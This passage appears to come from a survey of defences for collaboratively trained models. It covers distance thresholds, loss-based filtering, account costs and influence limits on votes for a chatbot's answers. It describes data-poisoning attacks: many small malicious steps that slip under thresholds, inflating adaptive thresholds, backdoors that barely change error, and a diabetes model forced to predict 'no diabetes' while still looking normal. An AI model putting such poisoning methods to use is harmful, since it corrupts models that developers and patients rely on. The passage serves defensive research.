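Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, are more pessimistic about defending a model that participants train together by exchanging updates. A common defence rejects or shrinks any update that lies further than a threshold $\delta$ from some reference, such as the recipient's own update. The threshold limits the size of a malicious step but not its direction, so an attacker who wants to move the model a distance of 50 can take 50 steps of size 1. Lowering the threshold slows honest participants as well as the attacker.

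A test of this approach on handwriting recognition had 18 honest participants and two attackers, who tried to set all the model's parameters to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the attackers made little progress, but participants learned nothing in 50 rounds even without an attack. With a threshold of 5, participants learned quickly when nobody attacked, but attackers could take almost complete control within 50 rounds. Letting participants calculate the threshold from one another's updates made matters worse, because attackers could nearly triple it by sending updates that increased disagreement.

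A test on medical data shows how a developer could overlook such an attack. Two of ten participants attacked a model that predicts diabetes, and it ended up predicting "no diabetes" for every patient. Its error rate still settled at 32%, the same as the best result in the original study of that system, because most patients in the test didn't have the disease.

Other defences test how an update changes the model's performance on a participant's own data. A participant with a tenth of the training data accepted 32–37% of harmful updates, even though everyone was honest and the harm was accidental. Participants with more data judged updates better but had less to learn from others. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that a participant who can recognise every malicious update already knows enough to learn the task alone, so preventing all manipulation would also prevent participants from learning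 from each other.

This conclusion depends on a strict definition of robustness, under which a single wrongly accepted update counts as failure. It is compatible with Christiano's result, because his algorithm doesn't identify every manipulator either, but limits the total harm they can do to the honest group. This limit is less reassuring for a neural network, because a backdoor adds almost nothing to the average error.

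The proof also ignores computing time. It assumes that someone who can recognise a good update can find one by searching through all the possibilities. In practice, checking something is often much easier than producing it. For example, a company can use tests to reject faulty versions of a program that none of its staff could write correctly.

Later work by Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) avoids parts of the conflict by giving the server a trustworthy dataset of its own. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, they prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the optimum, even if only one participant is honest and the server doesn't know how many attackers there are. This fits Raynal and Troncoso's view that good filtering requires knowledge, but the server can have enough data to judge updates and still have something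 to learn from the honest participant.

Differences between honest participants also make attacks harder to spot. In the handwriting test, when participants had different kinds of data, the model learned nothing under attack with any of the three distance-based defences. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) let participants share most of the model but keep their own final layer. The error for honest participants then shrinks with more data and more training rounds, without the permanent error that comes from making everyone use the same model. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from requiring a single shared model.

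Participants can also choose how much to collaborate. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) finds that they should rely less on the shared model when there are more attackers or when honest participants differ more, and that full collaboration is sometimes worse than learning alone. According to *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025), methods that tolerate more attackers can perform worse when there are few or none. Similarly, the Influence Limiter discards more honest information when it has to withstand more fake accounts.

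Many of these methods still depend on limiting the number of accounts. *ProDiGy* (2025), for example, assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the participants. If ten hospitals train a model together and anyone can join, an attacker needs only ten accounts to break that assumption.

### What an account has to cost

If each additional account costs an attacker $a$ to obtain and adds at most $g$ to the attacker's gain, opening more accounts is unprofitable when $a > g$. Identity checks raise $a$, and influence limits reduce $g$. If a platform cuts a new account's influence to a hundredth of its former level, and the gain falls in proportion, a check that costs the attacker 10 cents deters as well as a 10-dollar check did before.

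Strict checks also drive honest people away. Van Roy and Yan consider asking every user for a credit card number and conclude that on a site such as YouTube, where people don't buy anything, this would invade users' privacy and put them off. A shop could instead learn only from purchases, which are more likely to be genuine, but it would lose the information in page views and other plentiful data.

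An entry fee could compensate honest users. Suppose a malicious account adds 100 units of loss over its lifetime and each unit costs an honest user 5 cents. A 5-dollar fee shared among honest users would cover the damage. Christiano suggests that a platform might charge and redistribute fees so that additional malicious users do no net harm, but leaves the design open. The platform would need to keep the attacker's accounts from collecting most of the money.

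Reputation makes attacks harder because it takes time to earn, and it gives an account's owner something to lose. In the earlier example, earning it took only 14 ratings, so reputation alone would not stop a seller with a valuable product. It offers more protection when an honest contribution takes real effort, as in networks that pay for training updates.

Some recent work limits influence during training. *Fairis* (2026) addresses models that several parties train together under a rule meant to treat groups of people fairly. An attacker can exploit this rule, and the proposed method provably limits how much influence the attacker gains by doing so. The training system Gauntlet also makes participants earn the right to take part, but it needs a separate check for copies. The Influence Limiter needs no such check because it credits an account only for what it adds to earlier contributions.

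To apply the Influence Limiter to votes on a chatbot's answers, a developer would need trusted judgements to compare the votes with. Experts could review a random 1% of the answers that users vote on, and the developer could adjust balances only for those. Lying about the other 99% wouldn't reduce an account's balance, so the developer would have to start each account at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 to keep the same limit on expected damage. An honest user would need 28 reviewed votes, or about 2,800 votes in total, to gain full influence, which would take more than a century at two votes a month.

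Individual influence limits therefore suit paid raters, who may judge thousands of answers, much better than ordinary users. For ordinary users, a developer could keep a shared balance for a category of accounts, such as paying subscribers. Their votes would count sooner, but a fake account in the category would also have the influence that honest subscribers had earned.
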